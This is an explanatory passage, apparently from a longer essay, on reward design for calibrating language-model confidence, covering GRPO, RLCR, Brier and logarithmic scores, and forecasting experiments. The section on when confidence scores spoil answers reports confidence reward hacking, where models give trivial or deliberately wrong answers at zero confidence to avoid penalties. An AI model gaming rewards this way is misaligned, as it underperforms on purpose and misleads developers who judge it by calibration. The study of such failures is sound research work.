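When a test passes, training reinforces the overconfident forecast of 90% most strongly. Failed tests offset this, so over many tests only the forecast of 70% becomes more likely. Many human experts shade their forecasts to avoid risk, but training doesn't encourage this because it responds to the average reward.

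The last column shows how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, can favor overconfident forecasts. GRPO also divides each push by the standard deviation of the rewards for that test. The rewards are more spread out after a fail, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. The forecast of 90% then gets the strongest average push, even though the score is still proper.

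*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this effect with a logarithmic reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error, measured in the usual way by grouping forecasts by their stated value, was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Rounded to yes or no, the forecasts were about equally accurate in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

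### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

The usual way to train a model on questions with known answers is to give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. This reward also doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty for the confidence. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence in it. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

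c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². This is the p² rule that Othman and Sandholm found for recommendations, with the answer in place of the recommended action. As before, the expected reward for an answer with a chance p of being right is

p² − (q − p)².

Suppose a model can write two programs for a task, one with an 80% chance of working and one with a 60% chance:

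| Program's chance of working | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.32 |

The model earns the highest expected reward by choosing the better program and reporting its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the penalty gives the model no reason to choose a worse answer.

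*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from a different starting point. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. The model gets 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward for a stated confidence q is 2qc − q², the RLCR reward.

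Wu and colleagues first tried a simpler version, giving the model a random threshold before each question and rewarding it for answering or abstaining accordingly. This reward favoured the right behaviour, but the model's responses depended little on the threshold, and it refused too many questions even when the threshold was zero. They therefore averaged the reward formula over the thresholds and asked the model for a confidence instead. Rewards that favour the same behaviour can thus differ in how easily a model learns it.

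### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets covering other subjects:

| Model | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other subjects: correct | Other subjects: calibration error |
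|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer. On the other subjects, its answers with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time. RLCR spread the stated confidences over the whole range with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73%.

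RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis at test time.

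An error of 0.21 on other subjects is still large. On those subjects, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. This would be a serious fault in an expert who has to compare several options.

### When confidence scores spoil the answers

A Brier penalty on its own would give the model a reason to answer badly, because the model could most reliably avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Othman and Sandholm's expert could similarly recommend an action that is certain to fail and predict that it will fail.

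Damani and colleagues applied the penalty alone to a model that had already learned to answer 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to almost zero. In another version, the reward changed only how the model stated its confidence, not how it chose its answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62%, with a calibration error of 0.08. This separation is similar to a principal hiring a forecaster who has no say in her decision.

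A bonus for right answers prevents the collapse only if it is large enough compared with the penalty. The table shows the expected reward for an honest confidence under four rewards:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | RLCR | RLCR with twice the penalty | Bonus of 1 plus the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
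| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With twice the penalty, a deliberately wrong answer is worth more than an honest attempt that has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Their argument has three steps:

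1. If the score is proper, the slope of the honest expected reward at a success chance p is f(p) − g(p). The model has no reason to prefer a worse answer as long as this gap is never negative.
2. Under a proper score, higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one. So the gap is smallest at zero confidence.
3. It is therefore enough to check that a right answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one given with zero confidence.

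The difference f(q) − g(q) can be read as the model's share in being right. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly require that an expert's share in the project is never negative.

RLCR just meets the condition, because right and wrong answers both receive zero reward at zero confidence. It would fail with any heavier Brier penalty. The full logarithmic score fails however large the bonus for a right answer is, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. The logarithmic score can meet the condition if the reward treats confidence below about 0.5% as 0.5% and confidence above about 99.5% as 99.5%, and gives the score a weight of no more than about 0.19.

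Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of right answers on a modified HotpotQA, split by difficulty, and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset:

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
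| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Bonus plus logarithmic score, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
| RLCR with twice the penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Bonus plus logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

As the theory predicts, the rewards that fail the condition did the most damage on hard questions, because an honest attempt is least likely to be worthwhile there. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

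But the theory doesn't reliably predict how much damage the reward will do. With twice the penalty, the model should have stopped trying only when its chance of being right was below 50%. On DeepMath, it stopped giving any correct answers, even though training with the right-or-wrong reward gave 53% accuracy on the easier problems. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics dataset. Damani and colleagues had also found no such collapse when they trained their larger model on HotpotQA with the full logarithmic score. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. A developer who sees no hacking in one experiment therefore can't assume that the reward is safe elsewhere.

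### Five proper scores, five forecasters

Even among proper scores that cause no hacking, the choice of score affects what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five such scores as rewards for forecasting news events. A typical question asked whether the report for March 2026 would show US consumer prices up at least 4% from a year earlier. The model read news articles from before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and stated a probability. Its forecasts had no effect on the events, so there was no recommendation for the scoring to distort.

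The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. They used five scores: the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the spherical score and two from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. Beta scores weight some parts of the probability scale more heavily than others. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

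| Reward | Brier error | Calibration error | Average length of response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |

The Brier error is the squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would give an error of about 0.204. All five rewards improved the model, and each of the two best-known scores gave the best result on one measure.

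The gap in Brier error between those two is too small to mean much. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both training runs with three different random seeds, the logarithmic reward had a slightly lower average Brier error, 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also remained better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066.

The models differed more consistently in the kinds of error they made. The Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information about which events would happen, while the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation and less systematic bias. Turtel and colleagues suggest that random variation matters less to someone who averages many forecasts, and that someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the log-trained model.

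Why would five scores that all reward honesty train different forecasters? They agree on the best report but not on how much each mistake costs. The table shows the expected loss from two errors of five percentage points:

| Reward | Saying 55% when the chance is 50% | Saying 10% when the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0050 | 0.0167 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0038 | 0.000001 |

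A perfect learner with unlimited data would eliminate all these errors, however small the loss. Turtel and colleagues trained each model for only 200 steps. In each step, the model learned by comparing the rewards of eight forecasts per question, so it could learn almost nothing from errors that barely changed the reward. Beta(8,8) hardly penalises mistakes about unlikely events, which may explain why the model trained with it was poorly calibrated on questions where most of the events didn't happen.

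The comparison is good evidence that the choice of score matters, but weak evidence about which score is best. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every reward instead of finding the best settings for each, and they ran three of the five rewards only once. The models also wrote responses of very different lengths.

Tan and colleagues show that a developer can also make a model more or less confident through the choice of scoring rule. One of their rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being right. If the true probability is 70%, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while claiming 50% lowers it by only 0.047. A model that can't find the exact probability therefore loses less by erring on the low side. Across most of their models and datasets, rewards that penalized overconfidence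 more heavily produced less confident models.

This reward also passes their test for hacking, meaning it gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly. Yet the model trained on it answered only 33% of the easier DeepMath problems correctly, compared with 53% under the right-or-wrong reward.

### Confidence levels that the model never tries

Training can reinforce only responses that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that this severely limits what a confidence reward can do in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before any such training, they asked three open models how confident they were in thousands of answers. Each model stated a confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time, and it gave high confidences to its wrong answers too.

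Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but reports a confidence of 95% in 99 out of 100 responses and 40% in the other one. The expected Brier reward is much higher for 40%. But the average push towards a response in training is its probability multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds the average, which here is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If the model reported 40% half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, or 25 times as strong.

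When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its confidences stayed bunched around a few high values, and it barely improved at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy on one mathematics test was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This may also explain why Damani and colleagues got a smaller improvement from the same model on HotpotQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

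The remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidences before RLCR. Wang and colleagues have it answer each question 50 times, then give each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones a target of 20%, so the average target equals the success rate of 40%. They train the model to imitate an equal number of responses for each target value, but to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones. Adding this stage reduced the calibration error after RLCR from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

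A language model that has never given a probability like "40%" may need to see examples before it starts, whereas a consultant can start as soon as he sees that doing so is rewarded.

### Why advice is harder to train

These experiments all use questions for which any answer the model gives can be checked. If it generates 32 different answers to the same question, a program can compare each one with the answer key. The news forecasts are just as easy to score, because the model's prediction doesn't affect whether the event happens.

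This also makes it possible to train a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The reward depends on all of the answers and their confidences. On a medical dataset, the model's lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR to give single answers. But its first choice was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%.

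If one response recommends launching and another recommends delaying, our director sees the result of only the action she chooses. She has no answer key that would let her score the forecasts for both actions, the way Puri and colleagues score several diagnoses.

She could adapt the existing RLCR reward for the recommendation itself. That reward can be written as 2qc − q². If she replaces c with the utility y that she obtains and q with the model's forecast m of that utility, she gets 2my − m², which is twice the score for an expert who buys shares at rising prices. She could add a Brier reward for the evidence prediction. But she doesn't have enough decisions to train on. Damani and colleagues needed 20,000 questions, with many responses to each, and every response had its own reward.

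*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes a setting where training on real decisions would be more practical. Its model is used to send court letters to the right department of a public legal office. The office learns whether each choice was right, but a wrong choice doesn't reveal the right department. The office could still train the model by choosing each department with the probability p that the model gives it, and rewarding the model with 1 − p if the choice was right and −p if it was wrong.

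On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as a Brier score that uses the correct department for every letter. As in Chen and colleagues' decision markets, the training step in effect divides by the probability of the chosen option. It also has the same drawback, which is that the office would sometimes have to send letters to departments that the model rates as unlikely to be correct. Antunes and colleagues avoid this by training on invented letters whose correct department they know, so they can use an ordinary proper score.

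Simulation offers another solution, because it can run the same situation several times. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a model to predict how well each possible next action of a software agent would turn out, using the results of trying each one from the same starting point. The training penalises squared errors in the predictions, and it also penalises the model for getting the order of two actions wrong or understating the gap between them. If launching turned out 0.3 better than delaying and the model had predicted a lead of 0.1, the second penalty would be 0.2. Since the developers see the result of every action, the model gains nothing by steering them towards a predictable one, but a real product launch can't be rerun in this way.

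Some other methods reward a model for its recommendations without asking it for a forecast. In *RecoAtlas* (2026), language models search a catalogue and recommend a set of products, and the reward depends on the set's quality, judged against a hidden list of items. This resembles paying an adviser a share of the profit.

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with a full decision scoring rule, in which the model recommends an action for each possible piece of evidence, predicts the evidence and forecasts the resulting utility. Hudson's tests of steering used small neural networks, and the later experiments with language models rewarded unit tests for code, which a program can run any number of times.

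A firm that makes thousands of similar decisions, such as which supplier to use for each order, could try such training on its own records as they come in. It should follow the model's recommendations during training, because old records show only the results of what earlier managers chose, often for reasons they didn't record. A director with a single product to launch would have to rely on a model trained on other people's decisions. We don't know how honest that model would be about the launch, but the RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when the questions were about other subjects.
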